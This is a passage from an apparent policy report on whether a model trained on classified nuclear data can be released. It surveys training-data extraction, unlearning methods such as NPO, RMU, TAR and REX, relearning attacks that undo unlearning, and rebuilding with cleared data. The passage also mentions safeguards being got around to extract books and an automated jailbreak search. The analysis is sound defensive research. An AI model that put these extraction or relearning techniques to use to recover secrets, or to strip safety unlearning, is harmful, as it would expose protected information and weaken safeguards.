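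Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorized George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely, and it reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from the opening few words. The same model had memorized less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. The average across the collection these books came from was about 0.6% of passages.

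With an average this low, a reviewer of the laboratory's model could test random passages from the weapons reports, find almost nothing, and still miss one report that the model had memorized in full. However, passages from famous novels appear in many places online, and repetition makes memorization more likely. The model is less likely to memorize a weapons report that occurs once in the training data, although it might well memorize a figure that engineers copied from report to report for decades.

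Closed models also leak training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025 by supplying the beginning of a book and repeatedly asking for the continuation (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The table gives the share of the first Harry Potter novel that they recovered almost word for word.

| Model | Share recovered | Did they have to get around safeguards? |
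|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The team chose books that Llama was known to have memorized, and most of the team's experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, so safeguards can make a large difference. Still, these results weaken Zhang and Henderson's suggestion that filtering might keep a closed model from being born secret. If the laboratory kept the weights and let its partners send questions, a filter might reduce leaks without stopping them.

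Some larger claims are in dispute. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuning brings back verbatim text from copyrighted books, up to 85–90% of a book by its main measure. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this measure counts matches as short as five words, and that the prompts included detailed plot summaries which may have given away the wording. Cooper, an author of both studies above, accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine and that fine-tuning can expose text a model memorized earlier, but disputes how much it exposes.

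Cooper prefers the field's usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. This is sensible in a copyright case because it avoids mistaking coincidence for memorization. DOE would instead worry about missing memorized secrets, since a nuclear secret can be a single number or a paraphrased fact. Extraction rates for books therefore probably understate the problem for Restricted Data, though nobody knows by how much.

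Cooper also distinguishes memorization, which concerns the weights, from extraction, which concerns the output, and notes that not everything a model has memorized can be extracted. In the terms of Part 1045, a model could contain a secret that nobody has yet been able to extract, which is what supporters of the strict rule fear.

### What a recipient can do with the file

Someone with the weights can train the model further as well as question it. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used further training to recover email addresses that models had learned from a public archive of messages at the energy company Enron. The models had since been trained on unrelated Wikipedia text, after which direct questions recovered fewer of the addresses. The researchers had each model generate guesses, then fine-tuned it on those to which it assigned the highest probability, without supplying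 any true answers. Recovery rose by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models.

In one comparison, fine-tuning raised recovery of the email addresses from 42% to 63% but produced no gain in a matching model that had never encountered them, so the improvement must have depended on something left by the earlier training. The attack was much weaker on random pairings, which lack the patterns that link names to email addresses, and on models that had been deliberately made to unlearn information. The largest model had only four billion parameters. The results clearly show that a model can retain information it recalls poorly when questioned, but they do not show that every secret is recoverable.

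In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the more modest goal of telling whether a model had trained on a given document. They could distinguish the documents a model had trained on from others better by training the model further than by using methods that left its weights unchanged.

If the laboratory started from a public model, recipients could also compare the two sets of weights. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used such a comparison to pick out public documents that resembled the unknown fine-tuning data. A news classifier trained on their selection reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. *WARP* (2026) estimates the proportion of fine-tuning data from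 each subject area. Neither method would reproduce a weapons report, because the first can only find text that is already public and the second recovers only proportions. The mix of subjects in a weapons laboratory's files might still interest a foreign government.

### Why it matters that a release is irreversible

Zhang and Henderson warn that if somebody releases a model with Restricted Data in its weights, "you can't take it back". A released document can't be taken back either, but an official can read everything in it beforehand, whereas people may be able to learn more from weights as extraction methods improve.

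Small risks add up under these conditions. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody finds a way to extract an important secret from the released file, the chance that it happens within t years is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, or about 40% after fifty years. The 1% is invented, and some secrets become less valuable with age, but this accumulation is why a test result that looks reassuring for this year may not satisfy DOE. A refusal is also easier to undo than a release, because the laboratory can apply again when better tests exist, though the university partners go without the model in the meantime.

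However, the calculation assumes that there is something in the file to find. Let S be the secrets, W the weights and g(W) the result of any attack on them, now or in the future. Information theory gives the limit

I(S; g(W)) ≤ I(S; W)

where I measures how much one thing tells you about another, beyond what is already public. No attack can extract more information about the secrets than the weights contain. If the weights contain none, better methods and unlimited time make no difference. The prospect of stronger attacks is therefore a reason to distrust tests that merely try today's attacks, but it is not a reason to reject a method that can show the information was never there or has gone.

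Another objection is that the strict argument assumes an adversary with no limits. In a 2023 talk, Kegelmeyer advised anyone studying attacks to write down the adversary's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy, because this exposes unrealistic assumptions. The assumption of no limits is close to true for weapon designs, since a government that wants nuclear weapons could spend decades and a great deal of money on the weights. It is much less plausible for information about how metals age, because repeating the experiment might be cheaper.

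### Would the rule forbid releasing anything derived from secrets?

Taken literally, the argument that anything influenced by classified information must stay secret seems too broad, because the laboratories could then hardly publish at all. Weapons scientists publish unclassified papers that draw on their experience with classified work, and retired designers who still know secrets take university jobs.

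Supporters of the strict rule can reasonably answer that the safeguards for papers and people don't work for a file of weights. A reviewer can read a whole paper, and a retired designer has a legal duty to keep quiet and can choose to do so. But this answer justifies secrecy only when the weights came from classified data and nobody can check what they hold, so the rule should not apply to a model simple enough to check.

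A model's size limits how much it can memorize. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that GPT-type models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for larger models, one with eight billion parameters has room for about 29 billion bits. Sandia's initial collection for the federated prototype was about 150 million tokens. Even at 17 bits per token, enough to pick any entry from a vocabulary of 130,000, the collection would take up less than a tenth of that space. A model does not normally use its capacity this way, and pretraining has already used some of it, but its size gives no grounds for arguing that the reports could not fit.

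The same applies to a small add-on file that holds what a model learned in fine-tuning. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured about 2 bits per parameter for one such add-on and describes its estimates as lower bounds. At that rate, an add-on with ten million parameters could store 2.5 megabytes, or roughly a thousand pages of plain text.

The kind of model in the Sandia talks is at the other end of the scale. Their example of a defect detector is a decision tree, which sorts items by comparing measurements with just eight fixed thresholds. An official could read every number in it, check whether any is classified, and round off digits it does not need. Keeping such a model secret forever because it came from classified measurements would be hard to justify.

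But a narrow purpose does not by itself prevent a model from leaking its training data. Haim and colleagues reconstructed training images from classifiers that only sorted images into two classes. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found that models memorize until their capacity is full, after which unintended memorization falls as they begin to generalize. A defect detector with millions of parameters and a few hundred training images could therefore be riskier, per training image, than a smaller one trained on more data. Song and colleagues found that smaller networks were worse at storing hidden data but about equally good at their main task, so the laboratory may lose little performance by choosing the smallest model that works.

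A surrogate model replaces a slow simulation with a quick estimate of, say, one property of a metal. If that property is unclassified, the case for releasing a small surrogate is strong. If the property is classified, every accurate answer reveals it, regardless of the model's size or whether it memorized anything. *Fusing restricted information* (2017), which considers classifiers for military commanders, describes the aim as a model "strong enough to be useful, but weak enough" to avoid revealing secrets. A surrogate for a classified property cannot meet that aim, because its useful output is the classified information.

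## The case for removing the knowledge by unlearning

Supporters of unlearning accept that the laboratory's weights may hold secrets today, and propose removing them. A method that truly removed the secrets would also protect against future attacks, because there would be nothing left to extract. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal as weights that carry almost no information about the forget set, the data to be unlearned.

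Some unlearning methods come with mathematical guarantees, but *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that these methods need the second derivatives of the model's error. There is one for every pair of weights, which is too many to compute for a large language model. Researchers therefore use empirical methods in practice, changing a model and then testing what it can still do.

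### A worked example with invented facts

An unlearning method usually takes both a forget set and a retain set, which is the text whose effect the owner wants to keep. Suppose a company has trained a model on four sentences about an imaginary ferry, the *Alder*, and wants the model to forget the timetable.

| Fact | Where it appears | A model trained only on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| The *Alder* leaves Norvik at 9:00 | Forget set | Can only guess |
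| The *Alder* reaches Tamsin at 11:00 | Forget set | Can only guess |
| The *Alder* sails at 20 km/h | Retain set | Knows it |
| Tamsin is 40 km from Norvik | Retain set | Knows it |
| The crossing takes two hours | Stated nowhere, but both sets imply it | Can work it out |

If the goal is to match a model that never saw the forget set, the unlearned model should still be able to give the crossing time, because a model that never saw the set could divide 40 by 20. An unlearning method might still make the model less likely to output "two hours". The model would then get a direct question wrong, but anyone could ask it for the distance and the speed and do the division.

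If the crossing time is the secret, the company has to move the speed or the distance into the forget set, and the model loses a fact that was harmless on its own. The laboratory would face the same choice wherever unclassified results about materials together imply a classified one, a problem DOE calls classification by association. The owner has to make this choice when deciding what goes in each set, whichever unlearning algorithm is used.

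Researchers use invented facts in real experiments too. The TOFU benchmark contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. Since the authors do not exist, no model can have learned about them in pretraining. Researchers can train one model on all the authors and a second on only some of them, then apply unlearning to the first and check how closely it matches the second.

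### Raising the error on the forget set

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, takes the ordinary training step with its sign reversed, using only the forget set:

θ ← θ + η∇L_F(θ)

L_F is the model's average error on the forget set, and η is the step size. Each step makes the model less likely to continue "The *Alder* leaves Norvik at" with "9:00". The hope is that this roughly reverses the original training.

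The method goes wrong because the error has no upper limit. As the probability p of the right answer approaches zero, the error −log p keeps growing, and further steps keep moving the weights even after the model has forgotten the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the model quickly lost all usefulness and began to produce gibberish. Stopping early helps, but they saw no pattern in when to stop.

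In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, for example, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to remove hazardous biology from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Its score on four-choice biology questions fell from 83% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. But the method also removed nearly everything else the model knew, and its score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 82% to 28%.

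Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, weakens the push on an answer as the model forgets it. It minimizes

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p_θ(y|x) / p_ref(y|x))^β)

over the questions x and answers y in the forget set. The changing model gives the answer probability p_θ, the original model gave it p_ref, and β is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The resulting step is the gradient ascent step multiplied by

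w = 2p_θ^β / (p_θ^β + p_ref^β)

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1 and the methods behave identically. With β = 1, w is about 0.18 once an answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and about 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. In a simple model that Zhang and colleagues analyzed exactly, the weights' distance from their starting point grew linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

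Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, adding a term that rewards accuracy on the retain set. They counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish the unlearned model from the comparison model (a p-value above 0.05). When they removed 10% of the authors, only this version of NPO passed while keeping most of the model's usefulness. With the forgetting and retain terms carefully balanced, it also passed when they removed 50% and 90%. But passing means only that the test found no significant difference on at most 300 questions, which is weaker evidence than DOE would want.

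The unlearned model answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but with false details. This counts as success because a model trained without those authors would do the same. An engineer who asked about a forgotten material property might also get a wrong number, stated confidently, so the laboratory would have to warn its partners.

### A benchmark for weapons knowledge

Forgetting a scientific field is much harder for a model than forgetting 20 invented authors. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy to measure this harder task. The conference version has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the benchmark cost over $200,000 to develop. It doesn't cover nuclear weapons, so a good score is only indirect evidence that unlearning would work on Restricted Data.

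The questions avoid the most dangerous facts and cover knowledge that leads up to them, is closely related to them or forms part of them. The experts who wrote the questions then deleted anything sensitive. To check that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones, the team held back 122 biology questions it had judged too sensitive to publish. Unlearning lowered a model's scores on the private and public questions by similar amounts. DOE could copy this design for nuclear weapons and keep the private questions on a classified network.

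With WMDP, Li and colleagues also changed the goal from matching a model that never saw certain documents, as in TOFU, to removing a whole area of knowledge, including facts that appear in none of the documents used for unlearning. This is closer to what DOE needs, because the law protects facts wherever the model got them. A good sample of the sensitive pages might also be enough, so the laboratory would not have to identify every one.

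### How RMU scrambles the model's internal signals

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method Li and colleagues developed alongside the benchmark, leaves the model's answers alone and trains the activations at one chosen layer. It minimizes a loss with two parts:

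L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average over the forget set of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over the retain set of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

In these formulas, t is a token, h(t) is its activations in the model being changed, and h₀(t) is its activations in an untouched copy of the original model. The vector u is a random direction of length one, which the researcher picks at the start and keeps fixed, and c sets how far along it to push. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance, and α sets how much keeping old abilities matters compared with forgetting.

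The first part of RMU's training loss pushes the model's activations for every hazardous token toward the same meaningless point, so later layers receive noise instead of information. The second part penalizes any change in activations on ordinary text. Li and colleagues found that changing the weights of three layers was enough, so RMU takes little compute.

In 2024 RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 64% to 31% and its cybersecurity score from 44% to 28%. Its MMLU score fell by only one point, to 57%. The biology score of Yi-34B, a larger model, fell from 75% to 31%, and its MMLU score fell by two points. Both models are old, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026 Jin and colleagues found that RMU lowered the biology score of the much stronger Qwen3.5 from 83% to 44% without lowering its MMLU score. NPO, which had worked well on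 invented authors, lowered the biology score only to 76% and reduced the MMLU score by five points.

RMU did more damage to knowledge close to its target. Zephyr-7B lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, although it kept college-level biology and computer science. Li and colleagues had gathered harmless texts on biology and computing for the retain set, but these taught the model some of what it was supposed to forget, so the researchers used Wikipedia articles instead. They did not attempt unlearning for chemistry because they doubted that the benefits outweighed the loss of general ability.

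Li and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge without changing the weights. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answers from the activations of a model treated with an earlier form of the method. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for trick prompts jailbroke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the treated model after 2,500. The search covered just one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, which is too few to test the method thoroughly.

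### Making the removal last

Anyone who receives the weights can train them further, and doing so has often undone unlearning. Several groups have tried to prevent this. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made the attack part of the training. Their method, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and then repeats a loop 750 times:

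1. Apply a simulated attack, 64 steps of fine-tuning, to the current weights.
2. Measure how well the attacked model predicts hazardous text.
3. Adjust the weights from before the attack so that the attack would achieve less, while keeping the model's behavior on ordinary text.

In symbols, TAR minimizes

λ_TR × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

where L_TR is low when the attack has failed and the two λs set the balance. The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the team simply rewarded a high error after the attack, the model learned to make the attacker's error explode for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Rewarding predictions that were as uncertain as possible blocked the attack along its whole course.

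The team then subjected a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to as many as 26 fine-tuning attacks. Without any protection, the model scored 70.5% in biology. The attacks raised an RMU-treated model's score from 31% to 65% on average, but raised the TAR model's only from 28% to 35%. TAR did similarly well in chemistry and cybersecurity. However, it reduced accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average. Some attacks that differed from the simulated ones, such as fine-tuning a small add-on instead of the whole model, worked better against it.

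Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't spend a large fraction of what it cost to pretrain the model, because anyone with that much computing power could train an unprotected model of their own. This is reasonable for biology that anyone can look up, but not for Restricted Data, because a foreign government could train its own model and still lack the weapons reports. It might therefore find it worthwhile to spend heavily on attacking the laboratory's weights.

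Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used a cheaper form of the same idea, known as sharpness-aware minimization. They look for weights θ that minimize

max L_f(θ + δ) + λL_r(θ), with the maximum over all changes δ no longer than ρ

where L_f is low when the model has forgotten and L_r is low when it has kept its other abilities. At each step, they shift the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that most undoes the forgetting, and calculate the next update from there. The result is a model whose forgetting survives small changes to its weights in any direction.

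On Zephyr-7B, NPO lowered the biology score to 26% with or without this addition. Fine-tuning on 20 examples from the forget set raised it to 43% for plain NPO and 30% for the protected version. With 60 examples, the scores were 63% and 55%, so the protection slowed the recovery but did not stop it. The protected model scored 42% on MMLU, two points below plain NPO and far below RMU's 57%.

A related method trains a model so that its unlearning survives fine-tuning on an unrelated dataset, in the hope that it will also survive other fine-tuning. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a 23% average gain in robustness over RMU across six fine-tuning tasks, with no loss of accuracy on those tasks.

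Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of why forgetting is so easy to reverse. A few directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations, and ordinary unlearning mostly moves the activations along those. Further training then moves them back. In their analysis, the share of the change along direction k that an attack reverses is about

1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps in the attack and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. They therefore remove the main directions from the calculation, so that unlearning acts mostly on the minor ones.

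To test this, they unlearned a set of cybersecurity facts in a Llama 3.1 model, fine-tuned the result on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. With plain RMU, the score rebounded from 29% to 55%, close to the original 58%. With their best combination of techniques, it rebounded only from 26% to 32%, and the model's MMLU score fell by less than half a point. Most of the improvement came from the other techniques in that combination, since the score rebounded to 37% without the new one, and adding the new one to plain RMU made almost no difference. Still, this result is the best evidence so far that unlearning can be durable without ruining the model.

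### Moving the knowledge into parts that the owner can delete

In October 2026, Jin and colleagues took a different approach with REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models. Many recent models have this design, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5, for example, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. REX gathers the hazardous knowledge into new experts, then deletes those experts.

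The method first finds the experts that the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text. It copies eight of these in every layer and weakens the originals. Training then continues on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, while general text can change only the old ones and is processed without the new ones. Extra terms in the loss train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts. Finally, the method deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to what remains.

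As a check, the team deleted the same number of ordinary experts from another model, Intern-S2. Its biology score stayed at 79%, whereas deleting the new experts lowered it to 64%. This shows that some of the knowledge really had moved. The results for Qwen3.5 show how much of it had not:

| Treatment of Qwen3.5 | Biology score | Biology score after more fine-tuning | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
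| None | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| Deletion only | 62.9% | Not tested | 78.6% |
| Deletion and RMU, then fine-tuning the remaining model | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Deletion and RMU, then restoring the experts for fine-tuning and deleting them again | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |

The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences. Jin and colleagues emphasize the last row, where the score rises by only ten points. They explain that the router sends biology-related tokens to the restored experts during fine-tuning, so what the model relearns disappears when the owner deletes those experts again.

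That protection depends on having the deleted experts. The laboratory would have them but its university partners would not, so the row above is closer to what would happen after a release. In that row, the score rose from 32% to 63% even though nobody was trying to restore the biology knowledge. REX still did better than RMU alone, but by much less than the headline result suggests.

In the biology experiments, the loss of other abilities was again concentrated in subjects close to the target. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the drop in score. The laboratory should expect the same pattern. Its partners want to know how metals age, and much of that knowledge is probably closely related to the weapons material that must be removed.

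### What unlearning would offer DOE

None of these researchers worked with classified data, and their arguments concern AI companies and the public. Their most useful idea for a classification authority is to keep two versions of a model. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users, such as virology researchers, the original. REX produces both versions from one training run. Keeping two versions resembles the classified addendum that Part 1045 recommends for documents, and the owner would not have to plan for it before the original training.

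Tamirisa and colleagues also suggest that regulators could use tamper resistance to allow the release of a useful model while making it harder to misuse. DOE cannot declassify a file on that basis, because the file must no longer contain or reveal classified information.

The developers of these methods do not claim to meet that standard. Tamirisa and colleagues say that progress is possible, and they did not train their model to resist trick prompts. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some hazardous knowledge stays in the old experts and in shared parts of the model that the relocation does not change. After deletion and cleanup, Qwen3.5 still had about an eighth of its original advantage over guessing on the biology questions.

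Li and colleagues exclude almost exactly what the laboratory plans to do. They designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it just before deploying a model, and they state that it does not address relearning in models whose weights are public. It might therefore be more useful inside the classified network, where it could make a shared model less likely to reveal weapons details to staff who are not cleared for them. The weights would stay classified, so the university partners still could not use them.

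## The case for rebuilding the model without classified data

The laboratory could keep the existing weights on the classified network and build a second model for its university partners, starting from a version saved before it was trained on the weapons reports and using only data that DOE has cleared. Supporters believe that only a clean training history is convincing. DOE would mainly have to check which documents went into the rebuilt model, and classification officials already know how to review documents. Approving unlearned weights would instead require DOE to accept that the weapons information is gone, and the best unlearning methods so far have left some of it behind.

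Rebuilding probably has a legal advantage too. DOE would need a classification guide for models before it could declassify the existing weights, but a rebuilt model would never have been marked as Restricted Data. A classifier might still have to review it, and the rule on compilations could still apply, but it is easier for the laboratory to get DOE to agree that a new file is unclassified than to get an old one declassified.

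### What exact unlearning requires

Rebuilding aims at exact unlearning. Written out in full, with A for training, D for the whole collection and F for the forget set as before, a procedure U is exact if, for every set R of possible weights,

Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] = Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R]

The two procedures need not produce the same file, but they must have the same chance of producing any given file. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a looser definition from earlier work, which allows a small gap:

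Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning.

According to *Proof of Unlearning* (2022), approximate methods delete data at the level of the parameters, while exact methods delete it at the level of the algorithm. Whether deletion is exact therefore depends on how the weights were produced, and no one can verify that from the weights alone.

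As in the ferry example, an exactly unlearned model may still work out some of what it was meant to forget. What disappears is the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set. For a single example x with correct answer y, Triantafillou and colleagues describe a standard measure of this extra knowledge:

mem(x) = Pr[a model trained with x answers y] − Pr[a model trained without x answers y]

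Suppose a model trained on a report gives a metal's melting point correctly 95% of the time, and a model trained without the report does so 90% of the time because textbooks contain the figure. The score is the difference between these rates, only 0.05. It could be close to 1 for a surprising measurement that appears nowhere else.

Triantafillou and colleagues would call all this "untraining", because it reverses the effect of particular examples. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, even where it appears in documents outside the forget set (the examples chosen for removal). The two are the same only if the forget set contains every example of the concept. Rebuilding is untraining, so if one classified report were misfiled among the cleared ones, the rebuilt model could still contain classified information.

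### Ways to get clean weights

The laboratory can rebuild the model by returning to the company's original weights and fine-tuning them again on cleared documents only. The company had never seen the classified reports, so these weights are a checkpoint, a saved copy from before the classified training began. The laboratory cannot reuse any later checkpoint if it mixed cleared and classified documents from the start. Retraining the whole model from scratch without the reports is also possible, but it would require a great deal of computing power and the company's pretraining data, which the laboratory probably does not have.

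A laboratory that plans ahead can keep the classified training in a separate adapter. In the common LoRA method, the original matrix of weights W stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices B and A whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter made from B, with 32 columns, and A, with 32 rows, contains only 262,144, and deleting it restores W exactly. The laboratory could train one adapter on cleared documents and then a second on classified ones, and release only the first. The cleared adapter is trained first because the classified adapter would influence it if it were active during that training.

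Sharding applies the same principle to whole models. Bourtoule and colleagues introduced the method, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information passing between them. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the model's parameters before adding each one. The system answers a question by combining the answers of all the models. If somebody later finds a classified report in one shard, the developer retrains only that shard's model, starting from the copy saved before the report's slice was added.

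*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) explains that such systems can guarantee unlearning because they stop using every component that trained on the deleted data. The weapons laboratories' federated prototype could not offer this guarantee, because deleting one laboratory's copy would not remove its contribution to the averaged weights. SISA can reduce accuracy, because each model learns from less data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that SISA works well for simple tasks but needs other techniques, such as starting from a pretrained model, to limit the loss of accuracy on complex ones.

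### Confining secrets to removable parts

Gradient routing lets developers mix sensitive and ordinary data throughout training. It steers what the model learns from sensitive text into a reserved part of the network, which the developers later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called SGTM. Text labeled as sensitive changes only the reserved weights. When training on text labeled as harmless, developers switch off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabeled text trains all the weights as usual.

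Researchers tested a method called SGTM by training a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserving a small part of the model for biology. They deleted that part, then fine-tuned the model on biology articles to see how quickly it caught up with an ordinary model. It took 350 steps, the same as a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations, took only 50. SGTM slowed general learning by about 6%.

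SGTM also worked well when some labels were missing. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Less than 1% had leaked, which is impressive for a safety measure but might still be too much for DOE.

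Even with perfect labels, the weights that remain after deletion still depend indirectly on the sensitive data. The reserved weights are active when the network trains on unlabeled text, so they affect how the other weights change.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a successor called GRAM. They trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and four restricted subjects, including nuclear physics papers from DOE's public repository. Each restricted subject had its own removable module. Deleting a module had about the same effect as never training on the subject, and this held after a brief attack with half a million tokens of fine-tuning. Adapters on a frozen clean model did as well as GRAM when used one at a time, but worse when several were active at once. In tests on models with up to five billion parameters, the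 results of both methods stayed close to those of filtering.

However, GRAM's shared weights learn from restricted text. In the main experiment, each batch of restricted text had a 50% chance of updating the shared weights, and each batch of general text had a 20% chance of activating a random module. Setting both probabilities to zero would make the shared weights independent of the restricted text, but would probably make the full model less capable.

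To compare computing requirements, suppose the company's model has eight billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The laboratory's collection has one billion tokens, half cleared and half classified. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The table is based on a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second, and on ten shards for SISA.

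| Method | Chip-hours to get clean weights | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | 500,000 | The company's pretraining data |
| Return to the company's weights and fine-tune on cleared data | 17 | A copy of the original weights |
| Delete the classified adapter | 0 | Separate adapters from the start |
| SISA | 0 to drop classified shards, or up to 3 to retrain a shard with a misfiled report | Running several models for every answer |
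| Gradient routing | 0 after a pretraining run of about 530,000 | Planning before pretraining, and accepting inexact removal |

For this laboratory, the exact methods are also the cheapest. Gradient routing would make more sense for a developer that wanted to include sensitive data in pretraining. Shilov and colleagues say a model may learn more from the data that way than if it were added later.

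### What filtering experiments have found

Experiments with filtered training data are the best test of whether leaving out dangerous material makes a model hard to attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Another filter used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and restore those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

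The filtered models were then fine-tuned for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens to try to teach them the missing biology. They resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the other safeguards but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and they expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. This helps the laboratory, because a foreign government without the weapons reports could not fine-tune the model on them, and one that already had the reports would not need the model to learn their contents.

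The filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the question, and no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with such a question. This is a serious weakness for preventing misuse, but it matters much less for declassification because a user who supplies the secret already has it. The tests are a greater limitation. They were mostly multiple-choice, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so the team had to remove questions that models could guess.

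Removing whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. As a test case, they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on unfiltered data could predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model using only 1/7,000 of the computing power. It needed about 1/30 to match the largest document-filtered model. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, token filtering removed less knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

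Token filtering resembles DOE's practice of removing the classified portions of a report and releasing the rest. Rathi and Radford tested two forms of it. In the first, the model still processes the unwanted tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In the second, a blank placeholder replaces them. The laboratory would need the second, because with the first, classified text could influence what the model learns from the words around it.

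Filtering depends on finding all the restricted material in the training data. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from their data, filtered models did as well on the restricted subjects as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. The laboratory should do better, because its classified reports already carry markings. However, those markings may apply to whole documents rather than individual passages, since portion marking is optional for Restricted Data.

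### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether the student also acquires knowledge that the teacher has but does not show.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a comparison model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of the English-only model. When they fine-tuned it on Korean, it recovered the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A network with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Evidently, the bilingual model's weights still held information that did not show in its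 outputs, and training the new network to match those outputs did not transfer it.

This also worked with ordinary unlearned models as teachers, although the result depended on how good the unlearning was. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned weights instead of replacing them:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

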